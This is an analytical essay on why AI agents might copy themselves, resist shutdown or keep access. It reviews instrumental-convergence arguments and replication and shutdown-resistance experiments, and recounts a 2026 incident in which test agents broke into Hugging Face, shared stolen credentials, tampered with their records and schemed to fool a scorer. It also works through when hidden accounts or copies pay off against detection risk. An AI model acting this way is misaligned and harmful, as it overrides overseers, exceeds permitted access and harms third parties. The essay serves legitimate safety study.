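Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, builds an argument on this reply. The preprint starts with a goal that takes time to achieve and needs the agent to keep running, with the same objective, for all of that time. People can stop or redirect the agent whenever they like. Let X be how much of the goal the agent can expect to achieve if nobody intervenes, v the probability that someone does, and L the average loss when they do. The agent can then expect to achieve:

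X − vL

If L is positive, a lower v is better for the goal, other things being equal. This gives the agent a reason to make intervention less likely, whatever its goal is. The argument does not depend on picking goals at random.

Clark's argument therefore avoids Gallow's result about random desires, but only by assuming what that result leaves open. Clark includes only goals that need the agent to keep operating, so the claim that an early shutdown harms those goals is, as Clark admits, "nearly analytic", meaning that it follows almost entirely from its own conditions. The argument does not show how many possible goals meet those conditions. This may not matter much for present-day AI agents, because people mostly give them tasks with several steps, and an agent has to be running to carry those out.

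Gallow's point about downsides is harder to answer. Suppose creating a hidden account would raise an agent's chance of finishing from 90% to 95%, but detection would end the task. The account is worth creating only if the risk of detection is below about 5%. Clark largely agrees with Gallow on this point, accepting that knowing the direction of the pressure without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

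The argument also requires that the agent expects no benefit from being corrected. An agent that knows it makes mistakes may do better if a supervisor catches some of them. L could then be negative, and the agent would have a reason to welcome intervention. This restriction is serious because an agent repairing a program could easily break something that a person would notice.

Clark's argument gives even less support to copying. It explicitly excludes goals that the agent could achieve by delegating, or by starting a process that can continue without the agent. If a copy can finish the task, the original has delegated it and needs to survive only until the copy is running. Copying could still count as a way for the agent to stay in operation if all the copies were treated as a single agent, but the argument would then again depend on the copies sharing a goal.

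### Short tasks

Short tasks are a simpler problem for the thesis. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the milk. Making backup copies of herself would also only delay it, unless something was likely to stop her on the way.

The copying threshold rises with the length of the task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of being stopped in each hour. On a one-hour task, it has a 99% chance of finishing without a copy, so copying is worthwhile only if the risk of being detected doing it is no more than about 1%. That limit rises to about 9% on a ten-hour task and about 39% on a hundred-hour task. As people give agents longer tasks, copying becomes more useful even if the agents' goals stay the same.

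By this argument, an agent has no reason to remain once its task is over, unless its goal extends further. It may have an ongoing job, such as looking after a server, or it may expect its score to depend on something that happens later. An agent that tries to be as certain as possible that it has finished could also keep checking its work indefinitely. A task that looks short may have no natural end if it is impossible, as many of the tasks in OpenAI's test may have been.

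An agent can also keep access after a task ends even if it has no further reason to want it, as may have happened with the account of 26 June. In that case, the general argument would explain why the agent wanted access, but not why the access lasted.

### What counting goals leaves out

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks people infer too much from theorems like Turner's. He raised five challenges to the leading theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) focuses on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.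 Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor.

This is a good objection to inferring catastrophe from the usefulness of power. It is weaker against the claim that an agent might create an unapproved account or keep a stolen password, because the agent would only have to give too little weight to a rule. Thorstad also objects that Turner's theorem is about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs a claim about disempowering people. But a theorem about avoiding shutdown is more relevant to explaining persistence.

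His other objections apply even to modest versions of the thesis. In one, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By Turner's way of counting, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland. Similarly, if the toy case had five shutdown states instead of one, differing only in some trivial detail and each with a separately drawn reward, there would be eight end states, and one of the five shutdown states would be best in five cases out of eight.

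A defender could accept this result, but then there would be an easy way to make agents stop. Or the defender could say that a sensible agent would value all five shutdown states about equally, which seems right. If all five receive the same reward, shutdown is again best in one case out of four. But then the rewards are not independent, and the answer depends on what the agent cares about as well as on the number of states. Even the original figure of one in four depended partly on how someone chose to divide up the possibilities.

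Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent by counting shuffled goals. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who prefers robbery, but this does not mean that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of arrangements in which he would prefer a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that finding one that avoids bad incentives may still be hard.

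### Optimal agents and trained models

The theorem is about optimal policies, and nobody has trained a language model to be optimal at anything as complicated as working on a company's network. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks an agent sees only part of its environment, but they still expect their main conclusions to generalise. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to policies that fall short of the optimum by a limited amount, though a model that is nearly optimal in a small, fully described environment is still very different from an agent with a command line.

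Clark describes a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that deals more directly with training. They consider all the goals that would have produced good behaviour during training, and argue that an agent that has learned one of them will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This argument is also mathematical, and it assumes that training gives the model a goal. Clark also reports that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Training may produce a reinforced habit, a goal that resembles the reward, or something less clearly defined.

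Thorstad thinks that training on large amounts of human text makes the more extreme failures unlikely. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models do not take instructions as literally as the agents in the older thought experiments. But answering a hypothetical question is much easier than respecting a boundary when a task is blocked. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models tried to break into a server to complete a spreadsheet, although it could presumably have explained why an agent should not do so.

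## What tests of AI agents show about where the behaviour comes from

An AI agent that copies itself without being told to may have worked out that a copy would help it reach its goal, but it may also have misread an instruction, repeated something that training had rewarded, or acted out a familiar kind of story. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change something about the situation and see whether the behaviour changes too.

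### Rival origins and what each predicts

AI agents form subgoals that nobody gave them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions coding agents that decide on their own to download a software library they need. It is harder to tell whether an agent that copies itself or persists in a particular case is pursuing such a subgoal, because the behaviour could arise in at least six other ways.

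An AI agent may copy itself or keep itself running because a person told it to. It may be following one reading of an ambiguous instruction. Training may have reinforced the behaviour as a habit, which is one possible explanation for the probing that OpenAI saw in its models. The agent may be imitating the many stories in its training text about machines that fight being switched off. Another agent may have asked for the behaviour. Finally, if copies differ in ways they pass on, those that copy themselves most will become the most common, whether or not this helps with anyone's task.

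| Origin | If the goal changes | If the behaviour stops being useful | If a clear instruction forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | It continues only where it helps the new goal | It stops | It stops if the agent gives the instruction more weight than the goal |
| Explicit instruction | It continues as long as the order stands | It continues | It stops if the new instruction overrides the order |
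| Ambiguous instruction | It depends on how the agent reads the new wording | It continues if the agent's reading still calls for it | It stops |
| Reinforced habit | It continues in situations that resemble training | It continues, at least for a while | It becomes rarer but may not disappear |
| Imitation of training text | It continues if the scene still resembles the story | It continues if the scene stays the same | It becomes rarer if the instruction changes how the scene reads |
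| Request from another agent | It continues as long as the requests do | It continues | It stops if the agent trusts the instruction over the request |
| Selection among copies | It continues in the lines that copy most | It continues | Obedient copies stop, and any that ignore the instruction take over |

Clearly forbidding the behaviour is a weak test of where it comes from, because a ban should reduce the behaviour whatever its origin, with few exceptions. Removing the benefit of the behaviour is a better test, although a habit that was rewarded in training only while a task was unfinished might also stop when the task is done.

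The behaviour can also have more than one origin in the same run. For example, an agent may avoid a shutdown both because an ambiguous instruction leaves it free to and because it has a task to finish.

### Tests in which people ordered the copying

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities of AI systems, published a test in which the prompt told an agent to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,000 trials with 22 versions of the prompt. Each target was a deliberately vulnerable web application on a machine powerful enough to run the model. A trial counted as a success if the copy answered queries.

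Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), produced a working copy in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, or 19%. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36, but these two installed Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused an explicit order to copy in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of all runs.

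Palisade also showed that copies could make further copies. It launched Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, and within 2 hours and 41 minutes the agent had working copies in the United States, Finland and India. The researchers had set up each machine so that the target's name in the prompt pointed to the next machine. At each step, the agent passed the original prompt to its copy. Someone who found only the copy in India would see an order from another agent and have to trace it back through three machines to find the people who wrote it.

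The models did choose how to make the copy. They used several methods to transfer the weights, and some downloaded them from Hugging Face, the public repository for AI models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested the download. It was a subgoal, but it served an order to make a copy.

In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto went further and built a worm around a small open-weight model. The model worked out an attack for each machine instead of relying on a fixed set. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. (They also write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is 23.1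 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities that the worm identified on average.)

The worm's longest chain of copies reached seven generations. It took about five days to reach half the network, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of model calls needed for each target. The worm's copying was written on purpose, like the Morris worm's, because the researchers had made it a step that followed the takeover of a machine. The worm did not try to hide, but the researchers had left out any tools or instructions for hiding, so we can learn little about the model from this.

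Neither test shows whether a model would copy itself unasked. Air and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous self-replication attempts in its evaluations, although the capability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests also provide little evidence about selection among copies. Palisade's success rate fell from 19% for a first copy to 9% and then 6% for later ones, so there is no sign that later copies got better at copying. But the targets also changed, and a few generations is very little time for selection to work.

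### Tests that left the copying to the agent

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made some of the best-known claims about self-replication. In their first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they instructed each system to copy itself. They did the same a few months later in the main experiment of *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), and reported that 11 of 32 systems could make a separate, running copy of themselves. "No human intervention" here means that nobody helped after the instruction was given.

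Pan and colleagues then added three scenarios. In one, the new machine lacked some of the software and storage that the copy needed. In another, they told the system to avoid being terminated, so it was following instructions when it tried to survive a shutdown command. The third scenario is the most relevant to where the behaviour comes from. The system was working on an unrelated task when it found signs that people meant to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself to another device to keep pursuing a long-term goal.

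This looks like a subgoal, and it shows that a model can connect copying itself with achieving a goal without being told to copy. However, the scenario supplied both the long-term goal and the threat, and an AI discovering a plan to switch it off is a very familiar story, so the model may have been imitating that story. Running the same task without the long-term goal would help separate the two explanations. If the model still copied itself, imitation would become more likely.

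In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to make the situation more ordinary. They told each of 21 models that it was running as a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software can start or stop copies of a service on command. In one setting, the model had to keep its workload within healthy limits, and in ten runs per model nobody told it to make copies. But starting more copies is the normal way to handle too much traffic, and the researchers counted a run as successful only if the agent started more copies.

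Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model made more copies than it needed. Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies over its ten runs and never exceeded the requirement. Qwen-2.5-72b made 66 and exceeded it every time. The extra copies weren't needed to reduce the load, so they might show a tendency to spread. But the researchers suggest that a model may instead keep adding copies because it is unsure whether the task is finished.

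In the other setting, the prompt gave the agent the "primary mission" of keeping its service continuously available. It also included a warning that the cluster might shut down copies to save resources, and an instruction to take appropriate measures if this happened. Claude Sonnet 4 now made too many copies in 90% of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 80%. Zhang and colleagues call creating a separate deployment, safe from the cutbacks, an "escape", and also count it as completing the task. Because staying in operation was the assigned goal, these results provide little evidence about whether a model would adopt it as a means to some other goal. The prompt also left unclear whether "appropriate measures" included working around the cluster's own limits.

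Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as deploying a complete replica, including the weights, on other machines. But the commercial models they tested ran on the model developers' servers, so the agents were starting more instances of a service without copying any weights. Readers could easily misread the abstract's claim that over half of the agents showed a tendency toward "uncontrolled self-replication" as meaning that models escaped with their weights.

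The study's most useful evidence on this question comes from changing the agents' instructions. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in nine of ten runs, but in two of ten when Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use cluster resources. Qwen3-32b, with its reasoning turned off, went only from ten runs to nine. When the prompt also threatened the agent with shutdown if it failed, o4-mini made copies in three runs. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that self-preservation can override a rule, but the difference is one run. They also write that the Claude models stopped copying altogether, although their results show Claude Sonnet 4 still copying in every run.

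If models reasoned their way to the extra copies, they might make more of them with reasoning turned on. With ordinary traffic, Qwen3-32b made too many copies in eight of ten runs with reasoning and in all ten without it. When the cluster was cutting back services, it made too many in seven of ten runs with reasoning and in four of ten without it. Ten runs are too few to conclude much from either difference.

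*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports an earlier test of the same kind from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a decision to replicate without an external command as "autonomous intent". This treats the lack of an order as evidence of a motive, but an agent that starts more copies of an overloaded service may just be carrying out its assigned task.

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark by Yufei He and colleagues (2025), tests whether reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, makes instrumental goals more likely. Zhang and colleagues cite it as showing that models trained this way may spontaneously develop intermediate goals like self-replication. If the training does have this effect, it could be making models better at finding useful subgoals, or it could be rewarding the behaviour itself and leaving a habit. Comparing training methods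 cannot distinguish these explanations unless the test also removes the benefit of the behaviour and checks whether the behaviour stops.

### Threats, blackmail and loyalty to other models

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, its term for models choosing harmful actions by themselves, tested how 16 models (Fortune, 2026) act under pressure. In the best-known scenario, models facing shutdown found an email about an employee's affair, and some turned to blackmail. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested did something harmful at least occasionally. Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion.

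The scenario supplied the threat and the compromising email but did not suggest blackmail, so the model's use of it is decent evidence that models can connect a means to an end. But a reader of thrillers could also predict blackmail from an inbox that contains a plan to shut down an AI and the secret of someone involved, so the model may have been continuing a familiar story. Written reasoning that lays out the blackmail plan doesn't rule this out, because a model continuing the story would write that reasoning too.

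Air and colleagues describe an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The news of retraining therefore made copying more likely, as one would expect if the model copied itself to protect its existing values rather than out of habit, though the documents may also have led it to act out the kind of story they suggested.

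Some behaviour doesn't serve the assigned task. Fortune reported on a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models received a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven protected the other model. Their methods included disabling the shutdown and copying model weights elsewhere. Protecting the other model interfered with the task, so it cannot have been a subgoal of that task. It may have served some other goal that came from training, or the models may have been imitating human loyalty.

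*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to Anthropic's study, found something similar. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 once made an unauthorised backup of a model checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and did not tell the team. That backup is close to persistence without an order, although it preserved the checkpoint and gave Kimi no lasting access of its own.

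Here too, the researchers supplied much of the context. Gemini read records showing that it had already objected twice and that the project lead had then restricted its right to post, so it may have been continuing a role that someone else had written for it. In 12 of the 20 runs, it also wrote that the situation might be a test. Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by searching for failures, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn against using the rates to rank models. They also note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. That progress does not identify the cause of the behaviour, because further training could suppress it whether it was a habit, an imitation or a subgoal.

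### The dispute over shutdown

Researchers came closest to testing these explanations against each other in their argument over shutdown resistance. In 2025 Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when Palisade had warned it in the instructions that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this less often.

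*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a reanalysis by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice without any advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
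| Clear statement that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each, both with the clear statement and when the shutdown came after the task. If a model never resists in 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance in that setup is probably below about 0.3%.

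For the 7% figure, the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save the answers first. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses an even broader definition, and classes pleading or merely stating a wish to continue as resisting shutdown, along with seeking backups or copies. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the definitions match.

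The results count strongly against a powerful survival drive, at least in these models and this setup. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted most when told it would be wiped and replaced, and it would have had just as much reason to resist after finishing its task. A general habit of blocking shutdowns should also have persisted when the timing changed. Google DeepMind concludes that the behaviour came from trying to finish the task and from confusion about which instruction took priority. In the reasoning the team examined, whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to complete the task or at least save its progress.

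Gemini also seemed to treat the shutdown notice as a possible puzzle. When it failed to comply without an advance warning, its output raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge in a third of runs. With a warning, that share rose to 89%, but there were far fewer failures. A member of the team compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would assume they were supposed to find a way round this.

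A commenter on the post objected that the team had not refuted instrumental convergence. In the commenter's view, the models saw that staying on would help with the task but gave this less weight than an explicit order to allow the shutdown. One of the researchers replied that a model may avoid shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task, or because training has made it protect itself in general. He thought the experiment was fully consistent with the first explanation and gave no additional evidence for the second.

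They disagreed less about what had happened than about how much it matters. The commenter argued that a model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because each new instance can work out from its current task that staying on would help. The researcher considered this much less worrying if people can control the goal, and add limits to it, by writing them into the prompt. Both are probably right about the maths test, where the unfinished task gave the models a reason to resist and ambiguity let them treat resisting as allowed.

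Palisade replied that it had never claimed a general survival motive, and agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. But it disagreed about the remedy, because clearer instructions in its own follow-up reduced the resistance without eliminating it in every model. Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's, so the exact wording mattered even among prompts written to be clear. Palisade also argued that one can always find a prompt that removes a behaviour, and that it matters more how hard someone had to search to produce the behaviour, which in Palisade's case took roughly two attempts.

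An independent one-week replication, published by BlueDot, used Palisade's looser measure and concluded that apparent alignment failures can have mundane causes. It left open whether resistance would return under more pressure or when the shutdown looked like a technical fault.

One further experiment would separate the two explanations better. When the Google DeepMind team moved the shutdown to the end of the task, it removed both the model's reason to resist and the conflict between the instructions. If the environment instead saved and submitted the model's answers automatically before shutting down, the instructions could stay just as ambiguous, but the model would gain nothing by resisting. A model that still resisted would be following its reading of the instructions, or a habit. Another commenter proposed replacing the maths task with a goal the model had learned through fine-tuning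 (additional training on a narrow set of examples). A member of the team expected the model to resist more strongly in that case, which would make clear instructions a less reliable remedy.

### Anecdotes and controls

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took this as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim also produced long strings of signs until someone gave him what he wanted. Terrace's more mundane explanation had always been available, but most researchers had not tested for it.

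Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on AI: reliance on striking single transcripts, missing control conditions, vague theories, and words such as "intention" that assume what the experiment is supposed to show. In one test they discuss, researchers told a model in the prompt to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism, which was bad behaviour but also followed the prompt fairly literally.

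They are equally sceptical that a model's written reasoning shows its motive. In one study, researchers added a hint about the right answer to a question, and the models often changed their answers to match the hint. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20 to 30% of cases. This is a reason to trust Google DeepMind's tests with altered instructions more than its reading of Gemini's reasoning. Someone using such tests to explain a real incident has the same reason to doubt the agent's written reasoning.

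Summerfield and colleagues object that many experiments could not have shown that a model wasn't scheming. They don't claim that models have no undesirable goals, and they think badly specified rewards and human schemes in the training text could both plausibly produce scheming. Their objection applies well to tests that supply a threat and an opportunity and then report the most dramatic run, but less well to the shutdown reanalysis, which had large samples and changed the instructions and the timing separately.

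An experiment in the follow-up by Lynch and colleagues comes even closer to what the critique asks for. Models judged whether another model had followed its operator's instructions in 18 transcripts where it had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied one sentence about how the label would be used. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when told that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals out of future models, in 27.8% when told of no consequence, and in 16.7% when told that the opposite label would have this effect. For Claude Opus 4.8, switching the consequence to the opposite label cut the error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%.

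Neither a fixed habit of mislabelling nor simple confusion about the task would change like this. The false labels seem to have been a means of protecting the refusals, as one would expect of a subgoal. Nobody had given the models that goal in the prompt, so it presumably came from training. Clearer instructions again had a large effect. With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%, but about three-quarters of its calls now returned no valid label, mostly because it declined to give one. These results concern only labels, and the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. A similar test of copying would keep the task and instructions the same and change only whether a copy could help to finish the task.

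## The incidents of 2026: access that spread and lasted without an order

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face lacked the controls of an experiment, but nobody had planted a threat or a compromising email for the agents to find, and the agents left a far larger record than any of the laboratory studies did. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and Wijk and colleagues published their outside review, which drew on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. The two reports establish fairly well what spread and what lasted, but it is harder to say where the behaviour came from, because much of the evidence for one origin fits another just as well.

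### What the agents reached

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after taking the first compromised package server offline, and launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. Under the instructions, any other route would count as a failure.

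Some agents that got stuck looked for material from similar tests, and Hugging Face hosted some of it. On 10 July an agent found the 14 sets of user credentials that it then posted to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose data, including credentials for the company's live systems. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on one of the servers. According to OpenAI, agents had administrator access across several clusters of machines within 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers in all, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network and messaging platform. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

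Among other things, they took a 731 MB private file belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Along the way, they took over a CyberGym application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, and they stored files in someone's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

### What spread from agent to agent

The number of agents involved grew because OpenAI kept starting more of them and the new ones found the board. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, posted the first message on the main board late on 8 July. It had decided its task was impossible and was asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI launched more batches on 10 and 11 July, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

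Agents spread tools as files, which they cut into pieces short enough to post. They also picked up ways of working from each other. On 10 July an agent created an inbox, a folder where others could leave it messages. Hours later another agent looked at a similar inbox, noted in its reasoning that this was a new convention, and made one for itself. The second agent had to read the idea, understand it and decide to use it, whereas a worm's code runs on the next machine whether or not anyone there wants it.

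The attack on Hugging Face spread in much the same way. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. After another agent posted a working reproduction, hundreds switched from other projects to the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board in this period and found that over 90% soon joined, though some may have joined only briefly. In total, about 700 agents took part. About 95% of them were instances of OpenAI's internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but had its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test.

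No person ordered any of this, but other agents sometimes did. A successor to PHASEONE10841, which had the same task, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this successor. Some agents may have taken these requests for instructions. If so, the immediate cause of their behaviour was another agent's request, even if that agent had worked out the plan as a means to its own goal.

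The incident is evidence of access spreading without an order, but neither report describes an agent copying a model's weights or trying to. This is some evidence that none tried, since the agents had so much access and wrote so openly about their plans. But Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches across the transcripts, for behavior such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and none looked for attempts to copy weights. Their review also stopped at 13 July, six days before agents gained administrator control of a cluster inside OpenAI and read 956 stored secrets. That was probably the agents' best opportunity yet to find weights, though OpenAI does not mention an attempt on that day either.

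### What stayed behind

| What agents left | Put there | Still present or in use | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts with administrator powers on the first package server | 26 June | 5 July, when responders found at least one | OpenAI took the server offline |
| Add-ons that could run commands on that server | From 26 June | 5 July | The same |
| Messages and files on the second board | From 8 July | 19 July | OpenAI disabled 311 repositories on 20 July |
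| Hugging Face user credentials on the board | 10 July | 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| Material for signing administrator credentials | By 13 July | 19 July, by agents running a different model | OpenAI cut off access to the package server |

Most of these things lasted because they were on shared systems that agents in other runs could reach. Whether anyone meant them to last varies by case.

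The accounts created on 26 June are the least clear case. OpenAI's timeline lists two, karchive7dee-admin and minizfe78, created nine minutes apart. KArchive and miniz are software libraries, and agents on the later board often named themselves after their tasks, so these names probably come from tasks too. That is consistent with an agent creating an account to proceed with a test, but it does not show whether the agent wanted the account to last.

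The intention behind the notes is much clearer. Each agent had a budget that limited how long it could work. When PHASEONE10841's successor appeared on 9 July with a much larger budget, PHASEONE10841 decided to pass on its research and posted a file of its findings. The successor used them to organise hundreds of other agents. The board could also preserve information that agents had lost, because their working environments sometimes crashed and restarted, which returned their memory to an earlier state but did not affect the board. One agent found messages there that it did not remember sending.

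One practice also outlasted the agents that started it. On 13 July, agents began signing important messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. Wijk and colleagues found that a later group of agents rediscovered the board and took up the practice from the messages already there.

The signing material that agents reused on 19 July may have lasted without anyone intending it to. It was in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read, and OpenAI does not say that the earlier agents left it there for others. The agents that found it ran a model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, but with different training after the initial stage. OpenAI notes that they did not need a hidden program to keep their access open, because they could make new administrator credentials at any time.

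### What the agents believed

The agents knew they were taking a test and that Hugging Face was outside it. Many also judged, probably correctly, that their task was impossible. Their important mistake was misjudging how OpenAI would score them.

Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would go through their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned". Hundreds of agents broke into another company, largely to get round the check they expected. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

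Some agents also hoped that part of the scorer, or the target programs, might be running on Hugging Face's machines. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why they thought so, and the agents assigned to look for a connection found none.

Knowing that the intrusion was out of bounds rarely stopped the agents. One acknowledged this in its reasoning and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. The agents seem to have given the board more authority than they gave the people who ran the test. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

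Agents aimed to conceal how they had obtained their flags, and some tampered with their own records to do so. The reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined was almost always about fooling the automated scorer, and they found only rare and weak signs of hiding from people. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a 16 October Fortune article, is therefore only partly right in saying that the agents attacked to avoid discovery of their methods.

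### Evidence that the break-in was a means

Participation in the attack grew fastest between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues had the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in that hour sorted by the agents' stated reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
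| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents that sought general-purpose access come closest to what instrumental convergence predicts, because such access would be useful for almost any goal. But only three of the 100 agents lacked the scorer motive, so at least 63 of the 66 also wanted something specific for the test. At least 86 agents wanted both answers and the scorer, which narrows the disagreement between the two reports over which one the agents were after. When the analysis was limited to one main motive per agent, that motive was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about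 30%.

These figures are approximate. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the sorting, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check it closely. The agents' explanations were also often vague. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find something new in old logs and thought it could help others with what it found. Its search could have been a reasonable bet by an agent with plenty of budget left, or a habit of searching any system it could get into.

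The tasks that led agents to use the board are stronger evidence, because they do not depend on interpreting motives. Unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the discussion. If that 93% counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. Agents that could finish their task in the normal way mostly did not need the board.

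There is also some evidence that agents gave up on the attack when it stopped looking useful. PHASEONE10841's successor had hoped to use Hugging Face's systems to replace the target programs with easier versions. It dropped the attack after other agents reported no connection, but its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. Overall activity on the board also fell, partly because Hugging Face had yielded so little information about the scorer and partly because a large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July.

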